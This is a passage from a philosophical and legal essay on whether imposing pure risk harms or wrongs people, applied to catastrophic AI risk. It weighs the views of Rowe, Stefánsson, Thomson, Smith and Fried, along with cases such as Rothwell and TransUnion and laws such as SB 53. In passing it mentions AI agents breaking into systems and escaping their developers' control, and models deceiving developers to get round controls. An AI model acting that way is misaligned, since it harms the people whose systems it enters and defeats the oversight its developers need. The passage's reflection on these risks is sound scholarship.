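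Relying on frequencies also causes a problem. The same passenger is one of the people who fly with a neglected engine, many of whom may die, and one of the people who fly on a Thursday, hardly any of whom do. Both frequencies are facts. If her harm depends on the frequency, we have to know which group is the right one. It would also be odd if the owner's neglect harmed her under one description and not the other, since a stab wound hurts however it is described. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) concluded that regulators have no good moral reason to base rules on frequencies of this kind.

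Treating risk as a harm can also lead to double counting. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of getting an electric shock and another has a 25% chance of getting the same shock, which does 100 units of harm. If risk is a harm in proportion to its size, the first person suffers 50 units from the risk and the second suffers 25. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, though hardly anyone would say that one came off worse. Finkelstein answers that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so each person ends up with 100. But then the shock leaves the first person only 50 units worse off than if they had escaped it, and the second 75. It seems no easier to believe that the same shock does more damage to the person who was less likely to get it.

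### A blank cartridge and a bingo machine

Rowe has a more general objection, which he calls the interference objection and applies first to risks that depend on somebody's evidence or belief. Adam is sitting on a park bench. Beth aims a six-shooter at him and pulls the trigger, believing on good grounds that one chamber holds a bullet. In fact she has loaded a blank by mistake, so Adam has no chance of dying. The one-in-six chance exists only in Beth's mind, and her belief can't set back Adam's interests.

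It counts against Oberdiek, because he measures a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and Beth's mistake was reasonable. His comparison with a trap hides the difficulty, since a real trap changes the path whatever anyone thinks. If Beth believes she has set a trap but it has rusted open, Adam can walk there as safely as ever.

A natural answer is that the risk has to be real, a fact about the world. Rowe has another case for that kind of risk, Deadly Bingo. Beth owns a lottery machine with twenty numbered balls, wired to a gun that points at Adam and fires if the machine draws number 13. Adam, who knows nothing about it, has a 5% chance of being shot. Rowe asks exactly when the harm happens.

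If the risk itself harms Adam, the harm would have to begin when Beth presses the start button and the balls begin to tumble. It can't begin when she builds the machine, because the machine puts him in no danger while it is switched off. It can't begin when the ball drops either, because by then he has either escaped or been shot, and the risk is over.

Now suppose somebody can predict the draw perfectly, by knowing the position and speed of every ball and everything else that affects it. The predictor sees that number 13 will not come up. Rowe imagines a guardian who looks after Adam's interests and has heard the prediction. The guardian seems to have no reason to pay to have the machine switched off. But if the tumbling balls were themselves harming Adam, the guardian ought to pay something to stop them, just as it would be worth paying to stop a headache that was certain to pass.

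Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guardian who has heard no prediction would pay £10 million to save Adam from certain death. Avoiding a 5% chance of his death is then worth £500,000. That sum already accounts for the danger of a bullet. A guardian who believed the Risk Harm Thesis would have to pay slightly more, to spare Adam the risk itself as well. Rowe's predictor removes the reason to pay the £500,000, so we can ask whether the guardian still has reason to pay anything.

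One could reply that people can't predict perfectly, and that a risk harms Adam because of what we can't know. Rowe answers that the risk then once again exists only in somebody's mind, where it can't affect Adam's interests.

He rejects Placani's proposal on similar grounds. Beth insults Adam just as badly when she fires a blank that she thinks may be a bullet. If her conduct injures Adam's dignity, it does so even when there is no real chance that he will die, so the injury can't come from the risk.

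Some objections to the other proposals are stronger than others. Oberdiek's account has trouble with babies, who aren't choosing among options, though playing roulette with a baby is at least as bad as playing it with an adult. It also treats a trap that springs half the time much like one that springs once in two hundred times, since he holds that the mere possibility of harm spoils an option. These are good reasons to think that lost options can't explain everything bad about risk. But some risks may still narrow people's options, and Oberdiek needs only some such cases to support the Risk Harm Thesis. The interference objection is stronger because, if it succeeds, it applies to every case.

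### Risk as a fact, like temperature

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, accepts that Rowe has refuted the thesis if risks are either personal beliefs or frequencies. He proposes that a probability is instead the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have after learning as much about the relevant facts as anyone could. No such reasoner needs to exist. The facts alone determine what the reasoner would conclude, so the probability doesn't depend on what is in anyone's mind.

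Stefánsson compares risk with temperature. If it is 42 degrees outside, a run may be unsafe for Beth even if she has no thermometer and feels fine. Similarly, an undiagnosed heart condition that could kill her under stress gives her some probability of a heart attack. He thinks this probability can set back her interest in safety even if the stress never comes and she dies of old age.

He also answers the question about timing. Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, provided that pressing it gives the ideal reasoner some doubt about whether Adam will be shot. If someone can predict the draw with certainty, the ideal reasoner can too, and the probability of number 13 is zero. Adam then faces no risk, so his case doesn't show that a risk can fail to harm someone. If nobody could predict the draw even in principle, Adam does face a risk, and Rowe hasn't shown that Adam's guardian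 would refuse to pay to remove it.

This is a neat reply to the predictor, and it doesn't make the risk depend on what anyone actually believes. But if perfect prediction is possible everywhere, the ideal reasoner would give a probability of zero to every harm that is not going to happen. There would then be no pure risks, and the thesis would never apply. Stefánsson therefore needs there to be some facts that no possible reasoner could know. Rowe could then ask why Adam's life should go worse because nobody could have measured the balls accurately enough.

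The guardian's payment doesn't settle much, either, because the 5% chance of a bullet is enough to explain why a guardian who can't know the result will pay to stop the machine. Saying that heat makes a run unsafe for Beth means that it exposes her to a risk, and Stefánsson and Rowe disagree about whether an interest in safety is worth anything apart from the interest in not collapsing. Stefánsson has shown that a risk could be the right kind of thing to do harm, but it takes a further argument to show that it does.

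Zhou (2024) defends the preference account in *Undesirably risky affairs*. The paper argues that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm, and replies to the claim that there is no such thing as a harm of being at risk. Zhou acknowledges that this account is widely unpopular and that the dominant view is that people at risk have not suffered a harm. The dominant view is stronger on pure risk, mainly because nobody has yet explained convincingly what the sleeper lost.

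Hardly anyone concludes from this that the housemate did nothing wrong. Maheshwari (2024), for example, argues in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* that imposing a pure risk is wrong because the act the person risked committing would have been wrong.

### What people lose when they know

It is much easier to show that risks do harm through their effects than that being put at risk is itself a harm. A pedestrian who sees a reckless driver coming has to jump out of the way. She may be shaken for the rest of the day and take a longer route home for months. She is worse off even though the car missed her. Some philosophers think a risk can harm people only through effects like these or through the accident itself.

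But fear doesn't always come from the risk. Suppose the driver had a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting her and she thought it was one in two. Her fear is real, but much of it comes from her overestimate. A film can frighten people who are in no danger, so we can't infer from people's fear that a danger exists or how large it is.

### Three publics

With AI, it matters what the public knows and whether anyone can state the chance of catastrophe. The table applies each account to three situations. The first two assume that experts could measure that chance and that it was well above zero.

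| Where the harm is supposed to lie | People know and are afraid | People have never heard of it | Nobody can state the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and its effects | Present injury | None | Present injury to anyone who is afraid |
| Frustrated preference (Finkelstein) | Present injury | Present injury, if they would rather not face the risk | No frequency to compare |
| Fewer safe options (Oberdiek) | Present injury, if it narrows their choices | The same | Perhaps, since a possibility is enough |
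| Dignity (Placani) | None, unless someone aims at the harm | None, unless someone aims at the harm | None, unless someone aims at the harm |
| An ideal reasoner's probability (Stefánsson) | Present injury | Present injury | Present injury if the chance is above zero, but nobody can tell |

A teacher who read Jacob Coxon's warning in September may have slept badly since. She may put off having a child, or give up training for a job she thinks will not exist. If she would otherwise have slept well and had the child, she is worse off now, and she will have lost that time even if AI turns out to be harmless. We can count this as an injury without the Risk Harm Thesis, and anyone who says that fear of AI catastrophe has hurt nobody is overlooking it.

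A person who loses sleep over catastrophic AI risk suffers a much smaller injury than the one she fears, and it is harder to blame on the developers than it looks. If the chance of catastrophe is tiny, her sleeplessness is due more to her mistaken estimate than to anything the developers have done, though they are a substantial cause of it if the chance is large.

A fisherman who has never heard of superintelligence, and never will, has no fear of it, so we can find a present injury only by accepting one of the disputed accounts. Finkelstein would point to the fisherman's preference for not facing the risk. He surely has a general wish not to die in other people's experiments, but it probably derives from his wish not to die. He isn't injured on Placani's account, because the developers don't aim at his death and most of them would be appalled by it.

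Oberdiek's account is the most interesting to try because it works by comparing safe options with unsafe ones, and an AI catastrophe could leave no safe option. A walker who learns of the trap can take another path, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the fisherman whether he went to sea or stayed at home. It seems better to say that he would lose all his options if the catastrophe came, and that he hasn't lost them yet. If the risk had already harmed him by making all his options unsafe, he would have no acceptable options left, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that he has a boat, a family and plans for the summer, all as good as they were.

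Nobody can state the chance of catastrophe from real AI. Finkelstein's account therefore can't be applied, because there is no frequency and no safer group of people on another Earth for the fisherman to prefer. The forecasters' estimates are beliefs, so Rowe's interference objection applies to them directly. Whether anyone is injured doesn't depend on Hubinger raising his estimate from 10% to 20% or Yann LeCun keeping his low.

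On Stefánsson's account, there is a fact about the risk even though nobody knows it. An ideal reasoner who knew everything that could be known about the models, the companies and the chips would arrive at some number. If risks of this kind do harm, then developers are injuring the fisherman now if that number is 10%, but not if it is zero. Calling the risk speculative would then describe our ignorance, not his situation. A developer who said that nobody had been injured, or a critic who said that everybody had, would be claiming to know something that nobody knows.

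*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* describes two recent accounts of risk that don't use probability. One uses closeness instead, so a risk is greater when less would have to change for the bad outcome to happen. On this view the sleeper was in great danger, because the cylinder had only to stop one chamber further round. The other uses normality, so a risk is greater if the bad outcome would be normal in the circumstances. The paper tests both against the uncertainty and change that most decisions involve, and rejects them as guides to decisions. Neither would help much with AI. We don't know the probability of an AI catastrophe, but we also don't know how much would have to change for one to happen, or what would count as normal behaviour for a machine that nobody has built.

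Oberdiek doesn't need to specify how probable a harm is, because he thinks the mere possibility of harm can spoil an option. But almost everything people do carries some possibility of killing someone. If that is enough, a person who drives to the shops harms everyone she passes, and the charge against AI developers loses most of its force because it applies to everybody. Oberdiek limits his claim to risks that really narrow people's choices, but we found it hard to say whether AI risk narrows the fisherman's.

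Critics who want to use the Risk Harm Thesis against the AI companies face another difficulty. Finkelstein argues that people prefer to have a chance of a benefit, just as they prefer to avoid a chance of harm, and that satisfying a preference benefits them. On this reasoning, if a 10% chance of extinction is a present injury to the fisherman, a 10% chance of a cure for his daughter's illness is a present benefit to her. Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen have promised many such benefits. A developer could therefore accept that it has injured everyone alive and reply that it has already done them more good than harm, even if it has cured nobody. Most people would find this reply absurd, but it is hard to see how they could then claim that the bare chance of disaster has hurt them.

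The safest conclusion is that the AI argument's premise about injury is only partly false. The victims of the break-ins have been injured, and so have people who have lost something because of their fear. But the catastrophe has probably not yet injured the fisherman, so a critic who wants to say that developers are doing something bad to him should look for an objection that doesn't depend on harm.

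### Fear that comes from the warnings

If fear is an injury, the people who spread it seem to cause injury too. The teacher was not afraid of AI until she read what Coxon wrote. Jensen Huang has called it irresponsible to scare people. If the chance of disaster is zero, as he says, the warnings only do harm.

By the counterfactual test, a warning harms some of the people who hear it. A doctor who tells a patient that she has a tumour also distresses her. Nobody blames the doctor, because the patient can act on the news, and because it is her own body and she would be angry to learn later that he had hidden it. Someone who warns of AI has a similar defence, but it is weaker because the listener can do less about the danger. The teacher can vote, write to her representative or change her job, but she can't get rid of a superintelligence herself.

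The defence also depends on the warning being fair. If a warner has good grounds for saying that the chance is 1% but tells an audience that it is 50%, the warner is responsible for the extra fear, not the developers. With AI the true chance is unknown, so we can't calculate how far a warning exaggerates it, but we can ask whether the warner had grounds for the number, said how uncertain it was, and distinguished extinction from lesser disasters. Someone who did all that bears little blame for readers' distress, and less than someone who picked a frightening number to sell a book.

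A developer who blames the warners for people's fear may be right about a particular warning. The developer may also be using another of Sykes and Matza's techniques, condemning the condemners. This response is particularly awkward for an AI company whose own chief executive has issued some of the warnings. Altman and Amodei have both frightened people about a danger they are helping to create. If their warnings are accurate, they share responsibility both for spreading the fear and for giving people cause for it.

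If fear were the only harm of risk, a neighbour who saw the roulette through the window and told the sleeper the next day would have harmed her, while the housemate, who kept quiet, would not have. OpenAI's month of silence about the Medicare break-in likewise spared the staff of Services Australia a month of worry, but few of them will have been grateful for it. A developer could minimise this kind of harm by telling nobody about the danger, so fear can't be the main objection to imposing risk on people.

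## Whether conduct can be wrong when nobody is hurt

Suppose Rowe is right that the housemate who played Russian roulette on the sleeping woman did her no harm. If conduct is wrong only when it injures someone, as the third premise of the argument about AI holds, the housemate did nothing wrong. Hardly anyone will believe that. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points to some signs that the game infringed the sleeper's rights. The player's enjoyment, however great, could not justify it. Anyone who walked in at the right moment would have been entitled to use force to stop it. A court could punish the player, perhaps severely, unless she had a strong reason or excuse.

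A single counterexample shows that the premise is false as stated. But roulette is an easy case, because the housemate stood to gain only a few minutes' amusement, and AI developers can reply that they are trying to cure diseases. Whether the premise is also false in their case depends on what makes the roulette wrong.

### A right not to be put at risk

The simplest explanation is that the sleeper has a right not to be put at risk of harm by other people. Philosophers call this claim the Risk Thesis. It doesn't depend on the Risk Harm Thesis, because an act can violate someone's rights without harming them, as when a trespasser crosses a landowner's property and leaves no trace.

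The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its modern form in her 1985 essay "Imposing Risks", which also introduced the term "pure risk". She asked whether risk raises a moral problem of its own. If risky conduct can be wrong when no harm follows, she wrote, then moral theory also has to specify "what risks of what harms we may or may not impose in what circumstances" (quoted in Fried 2012, *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*).

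In one of the essay's cases, Thomson turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She claims that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. Zimmerman objected in 2006 that these claims can't both be true. He thinks she was allowed to turn on the stove, so it is false that she ought not to have caused the death. The housemate can do wrong without hurting anyone, and if Zimmerman is right, a person can also kill someone without doing wrong.

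Thomson doubted that people have a right not to be put at risk. In *The Realm of Rights* (Thomson, 1990), she imagines a man who clears his land and throws a log into the highway. Somebody who walks that way to work every morning sees the log in time and steps round it. If every risk infringes a right, the man has infringed the rights of everyone who could have tripped, including somebody in Hong Kong who might have flown in. If only high risks infringe a right, we need to know how high the risk must be. But the log might have bruised the walker, broken his arm or broken his neck, so there is no single harm whose probability we could measure.

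She concluded that roulette is wrong simply because it imposes a high risk without justification. Throwing the log poses only a small risk to any one walker, and it is wrong mainly because it is illegal. It is illegal partly because the danger would grow dramatically if everyone were allowed to dump debris on the road. If the town had set aside that stretch of highway for dumping, the man would have done nothing wrong, even though the walker goes that way every day.

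Thomson's view defeats the premise, but it leaves the sleeper without a rights-based complaint of her own. McCarthy (1997) argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that she has one.

### Toast and a hundred thousand revolvers

A right against all risk seems to forbid driving, since every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, and even making toast, since a toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbour. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* is named after this difficulty.

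McCarthy answers that people may sometimes infringe rights. Suppose you are on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it, but I owe you compensation afterwards, which suggests that I did infringe your right. McCarthy thinks an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a certain one-unit harm. An ordinary drive imposes a tiny burden, so a little convenience justifies it. Speeding needs a much better reason, such as getting an injured passenger to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation would normally need her consent, because no amount of good would be enough to justify it.

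Smith objects that if a wish for toast can justify infringing a right, the right isn't worth much. The obvious alternative is a right against high risks only, but he shows that this works badly too. Suppose the limit is one chance in 500,000, and the player chooses at random among 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of death is then one in 600,000, so the game infringes no right, yet it would still be outrageous.

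Another of Smith's objections, taken from McCarthy, concerns a man getting rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with his neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he pours it into a river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance of harm. A limit on individual risk set between those two figures would protect the neighbour but none of the people downstream, although the chance that at least one of them is harmed is nearly two-thirds.

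McCarthy distinguishes making toast from playing very safe roulette by intention, since the roulette player means to impose a risk and the cook doesn't. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken. A stranger offers to make him toast if he will play the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour. The man wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but accepting would still be monstrous.

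Smith proposes changing what "high risk" means. Besides how probable an outcome is, we can ask how abnormal it would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. If the sleeper died in the 100,000-revolver game, the death would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and might as well have been in that one. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would want to know about the wiring, the smoke alarm and whether the cook had gone out. Smith holds that we have a right that others not act in ways that could harm us without anything abnormal happening. Playing roulette with any number of revolvers violates this right, but making toast does not.

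Smith admits that this view has an awkward consequence. If the river runs behind a high fence on private land, a person could reach the chemical only by trespassing and climbing, so harm to anyone would be abnormal. Pouring the chemical in would then infringe nobody's rights, even if so many people lived downstream that somebody would probably climb the fence.

Applied to AI, the proposal leads back to a familiar dispute over how abnormal a catastrophe would be. When Gary Marcus complains that nobody has explained how a machine would get from having a motive to killing every human being, he is in effect saying that extinction would be highly abnormal. Evan Hubinger says that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If a company switched on a superintelligent machine without such a plan and it turned against people, few of Hubinger's colleagues would think the event needed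 explaining. Present models run under restrictions and monitoring, so a mass killing would need a string of failures, each of which would call for an explanation. Whether a company violates Smith's right therefore depends heavily on its safeguards. Outsiders can inspect safeguards but not a probability, yet a company could have enough safeguards to satisfy Smith and still leave the probability of catastrophe uncomfortably high.

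### The same act, before and after

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, thinks much of this literature addresses a problem that doesn't exist. She writes that imposing a risk and causing a harm are "identical conduct viewed from an ex ante and ex post perspective". Ex ante means judged by people's prospects before the outcome is known, and ex post means judged by what happens to them.

A drunk driver can choose whether to drive, but whether he hits someone may depend on a pedestrian being a foot further out on the crossing when he gets there. If his conduct is wrong only when it injures someone, nobody can tell him whether he is doing wrong until it is too late to stop, so the rule can't guide anyone's choices. It also protects rights poorly, because compensation after an accident is at best a substitute for not having the accident. After an AI catastrophe, there might be nobody left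 to pay compensation or nobody left to receive it.

Fried traces the mistake to confusing which risks the state should allow with who should bear the cost when things go wrong. Injury matters a great deal to compensation, since without a loss there is usually nothing to pay for. In her view, scholars who study private lawsuits, such as Ernest Weinrib, wrongly infer from this that conduct must also injure someone to be wrong.

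Many people will feel that a drunk driver who kills someone has done something worse than one who hits nobody. Fried can agree that the driver who kills owes more and will feel more remorse. Her argument requires only that both men made the same bad decision on the same information, and that someone should have taken away both men's keys.

Her argument only partly supports critics of AI. She doubts that anyone has found a workable way to judge useful but risky conduct other than weighing its expected benefits against its expected costs, and AI developers often defend themselves in those terms. If she is right, they can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody has been hurt, but they can still argue that the risk is worth taking.

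### Laws that act before anyone is hurt

Criminal law does not always require that somebody be hurt. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. A person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Code presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, even if the one pointing it believes it isn't loaded, so the housemate would be guilty.

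The definition fits AI developers less neatly. They would say that the risk is justified, and a prosecutor would have to show that it was substantial, though nobody can calculate its size. The definition also requires conscious disregard, which oddly favors people who see no danger. If Jensen Huang sincerely puts the chance of disaster at zero, he isn't consciously disregarding anything, but Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could be, because they have said in public that the danger is real.

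Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks to health as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in cooling towers at the Science Museum in London, though nobody had fallen ill. The museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had shown no actual risk to the public, but the Court of Appeal upheld their conviction in 1993. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that the court took "risk" to mean the possibility of danger, because requiring actual danger would cause "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

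Nine years later, bacteria from the cooling towers of a council building in Barrow-in-Furness caused an outbreak that killed seven people, according to *Legionella*, a university safety circular (Taylor, 2007). The council pleaded guilty to failing in its duty under the same section of the same Act, according to a judgment published by The National Archives. The two cases illustrate Fried's point. The museum and the council had both exposed the public to bacteria from their towers, and the law treated both as breaching the same duty, although nobody died in the London case.

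If the possibility of danger were the whole test, almost any building would fail it. But employers escape liability if they did everything reasonably practicable, so most of the argument in such cases concerns precautions. It also helped the prosecution that doctors already knew what the bacteria do to people, and there is no equivalent knowledge about AI yet.

Recent laws on AI follow the same pattern. Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter bill. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Large developers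 must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whether or not anybody dies.

The law's rules on reporting incidents are less consistent. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round its controls counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes and steals only data could meet neither definition.

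The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. A company that skips the assessment breaks the law even if no harm follows. The Act doesn't set an acceptable chance of catastrophe, so it regulates how developers handle the risk but leaves open whether they should be taking it.

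### Courts that wait for damage

Negligence law takes the opposite approach. A claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm caused by the breach (Adar and Perry 2022, *Negligence Without Harm*). A smoker in Oregon sued the tobacco company Philip Morris because years of smoking had raised her risk of lung cancer. The state's supreme court dismissed her claim in 2008 because the threat of future harm was not enough. In 1997, the US Supreme Court also ruled against Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter whose employer had negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. Because he had no symptoms, he could not recover damages for his fear of cancer or the cost of medical check-ups.

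The leading English case is Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co (2007). The claimants had breathed in asbestos because of their employers' negligence and had developed pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue on the membrane around the lungs. The plaques almost never cause symptoms and don't turn into other diseases. But they show that a person has inhaled asbestos, which can separately cause fatal illness, and the claimants were anxious about that. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their claims because damage means being appreciably worse off, and symptomless plaques left nobody worse off. The judges also held that neither the risk of future disease nor worry about it counts as damage, and that plaques, risk and worry could not be combined to make a claim. Anyone who later fell ill could still sue. The Scottish Parliament disagreed, and in 2009 it passed an Act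 allowing people in Scotland to claim damages for plaques.

In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a different question, whether people whom a company has exposed to a risk may sue in federal court. A car dealer had refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar flags in their files. The court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered a concrete injury, and that the other 6,332 had not, because nobody outside the company had seen their flags.

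Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion uses an example much like the woman on the crossing. A woman drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. Ordinarily, she would have reason to celebrate rather than sue. Kavanaugh allowed that someone facing a serious and imminent risk may ask a court to prevent it, but not to award damages for it.

These cases give little support to a developer who wants to rely on them. The employers in Rothwell had been negligent, and a jury had found that TransUnion broke the law in its treatment of all 8,185 people. The judges were deciding who may claim money or bring a case. Kavanaugh explicitly left it to the government to enforce the law on behalf of people who have suffered no concrete injury. The decisions support the premise only if conduct is wrong exactly when somebody can sue over it, and on that view drunk driving would not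 be wrong until it caused a crash.

Adar and Perry still propose changing negligence law so that people can sue over the creation of foreseeable, unreasonable risk, whether or not harm follows. They argue that it is incoherent for the law to recognize a duty of care and then ignore every breach that causes no harm. They also consider this unfair, because someone who has been wronged can only hope that the danger passes. And if the aim is to prevent careless conduct, they argue, waiting for an injury is an indirect way to do it. Courts could instead order the conduct to stop, or award nominal damages, punitive damages or damages in proportion to the risk.

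With AI, ordering a particular test would work better than awarding damages in proportion to the risk. Such damages require a probability that neither forecasters nor judges can determine, and almost everyone alive could claim them. An order to test doesn't require a probability. But the claimant would still have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable, so the reform would not settle the dispute about evidence.

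### Who agreed, who gains and who took care

People who believe in a right not to be put at risk usually limit it so that ordinary life can go on. The most familiar limit is consent. A volunteer in a medical experiment, for example, has no complaint about risks she understood and accepted. But nobody has asked the public to accept catastrophic AI risk. Clicking through a chatbot's terms of service isn't agreeing to a chance of extinction, and people who have never used a chatbot face the same chance.

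In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at experimental self-driving taxis and slashed their tyres. One of the taxis had nearly hit one couple's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said, in an interview that Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) quote in *Dominating Risk Impositions*.

Asking everybody for consent would be impossible, and a single refusal would stop any technology. McCarthy accepts that people needn't seek consent if doing so would be unduly onerous. But he says this about risks that are already justified by the good they do, so a developer can't justify a risk by saying that asking is difficult.

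Even if it is enough that people would agree to a risk if asked, Haines (2019) argues in *Risk, Consent, and Externalities* that we can infer this consent only when those who create the risk and those who bear it share adequate institutions, which regulate the risk, compensate those it harms and give them a say. Someone who lives near a motorway may share such institutions with the drivers. But no institution could compensate anyone for extinction, and the people exposed to AI live in every country, where most of them have no vote over the governments of the countries where the companies are based. Even Australia, a rich democracy with a government to speak for it, learned that an American company's agent had entered one of its systems only when the company chose to write.

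Fair exchange justifies many of the risks that nobody consents to individually. Drivers endanger one another, and in return each of them gets to drive. AI developers can fairly say that they are in danger too, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them and their children. But the fisherman imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI, so although both are in danger, there is no exchange. The benefits are also shared unevenly. Many people already use chatbots for free, and the fisherman's daughter may one day get a medicine that AI helped to discover. The investors and employees of AI companies about to go public stand to gain much more, and sooner.

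Lercher, in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, defends a right against pollution that forbids only negligent, reckless or intentional risks, and that weightier reasons can override. On this view, a careful developer infringes nobody's rights. Being careful includes investigating the facts. Oberdiek's later book on risk, which Jotwell reviews, holds that people have a duty to take reasonable care to do this before they act, within the limits of what they can be expected to know.

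By this standard, AI companies have a mixed record. They test their models before release, publish assessments of the danger and have promised access to outside evaluators. OpenAI is spending heavily to look for past incidents. But it missed warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic turned away Britain's AI Security Institute.

Courts have long been wary of defendants who say they were as careful as their rivals, as an AI developer might. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for lost barges because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although carrying them was not yet general practice. Judge Learned Hand observed that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a precaution it ought to take.

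### Expected benefits and democratic permission

The developers' best answer is to grant that imposing a risk may be wrong even if nobody is hurt, and to argue that this risk is justified. AI could save an enormous number of lives, and elected governments know about the danger because the companies have told them. Those governments have chosen to regulate the technology and let it continue, which is about as much permission as any inventor of a dangerous and useful machine has had.

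The claim about benefits can be tested roughly. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI halved that number for the next ten years. It would save 300 million lives, or 3.75% of a population of eight billion, which would balance a 3.75% chance of killing everyone. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, the gamble looks excellent, because preventing one death in twenty over the decade would be enough to pay for it. At Hubinger's figure of 10%, the expected loss is 800 million people, which is more than all the deaths in the world in ten years. AI could abolish death for a decade and still fall short. (Counting benefits over a longer period would help the developers, and counting people who are not yet born would change the sums again.)

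These totals hide differences between people. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has about a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. Over those ten years, an AI that removed his risk of dying entirely would still leave him worse off if it had more than a 1% chance of killing him. His grandfather might reasonably accept the AI's risk. Fried's opponents object to adding up their gains and losses because doing so treats a benefit to one person as if it made up for a danger to another.

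The comparison with a world without AI leaves out the developers' choice of how fast to go. On the same generous assumption, 30 million more people would die for each year of delay, or nearly 0.4% of everyone alive. A year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. That should be easy to imagine for someone who believes the 10% estimate, but on the 0.38% estimate, one year would have to remove practically all of the danger. All of this rests on guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. But a company whose senior staff put the risk above 10% can't easily use expected benefits to explain its hurry.

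Democratic permission can affect whether conduct is wrong. In Thomson's example, if a town sets aside a stretch of road for dumping, it is all right to throw a log there. Newsom, an elected governor, vetoed the stricter bill and signed the milder one, and a developer that meets its duties under Californian and European law has some claim to public approval.

However, the town can set aside the road because the people who walk on it are mostly its own citizens, who can vote against the plan or take another route. California has no such authority over the fisherman. Approval also counts for less when people don't know what they are approving. OpenAI kept the Medicare break-in to itself for a month, and none of the companies could tell the New York City Council how large the worst-case risk was. The companies may honestly not have known, but without that information the council couldn't have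 given informed permission on anyone's behalf.

Some things are wrong even if a whole community agrees to them. Smith mentions Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which villagers draw lots every year and stone the loser to death. This is wrong even though the practice is old and everyone takes part. Building AI is not like stoning a neighbour, but the story shows that public acceptance can't fully justify a risk of death. There also have to be real benefits and good precautions.

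Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that even a good bargain can be objectionable if one side has all the power to make it. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because his comfort depends on the master's goodwill. In their view, people suffer a similar injustice when someone else can decide, without any effective check, how much danger they will face. They call this domination a moral harm, but it lies in the relationship between people, and a person can suffer it without being hurt. This account describes the Chandler parents' complaint better than any estimate of the taxis' accident rate could, and it may also describe what many people feel about AI. It applies to careful developers as well as reckless ones, since both decide for everyone else.

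The remedy on this account is a check that the developer doesn't control. Amodei's call for independent evaluation and coordination between governments goes some way towards one. How far it goes depends on whether the evaluators can stop a model's training or release, or whether the company can dismiss them.

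## Victims who are unknown, not yet born or only possible

Someone who accepts that risky conduct can be wrong may still ask whom AI developers are supposed to be wronging. One premise of the argument about AI is that an injury needs an identifiable victim. Nobody can name the people AI might one day kill, so on this premise nobody has a grievance.

"Identifiable" can mean identifiable beforehand or identifiable afterwards. Suppose a factory sends out contaminated baby food that will kill about one in 10,000 babies who eat it. Nobody can name a victim when the lorries leave, but a month later some parents can. If the premise requires only that somebody could identify the victims afterwards, it is plausible, but then the factory has injured people, and an AI company whose machine killed people would have injured them too. If the premise requires that somebody could identify the victims beforehand,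 it implies that the factory has injured no one, which hardly anybody would accept.

So the version of the premise that would help a developer is false. It probably still persuades people because "future victims" sounds like a single group we know very little about. The phrase actually covers several groups, and the excuses that work for one mostly fail for the others.

### Four kinds of victim

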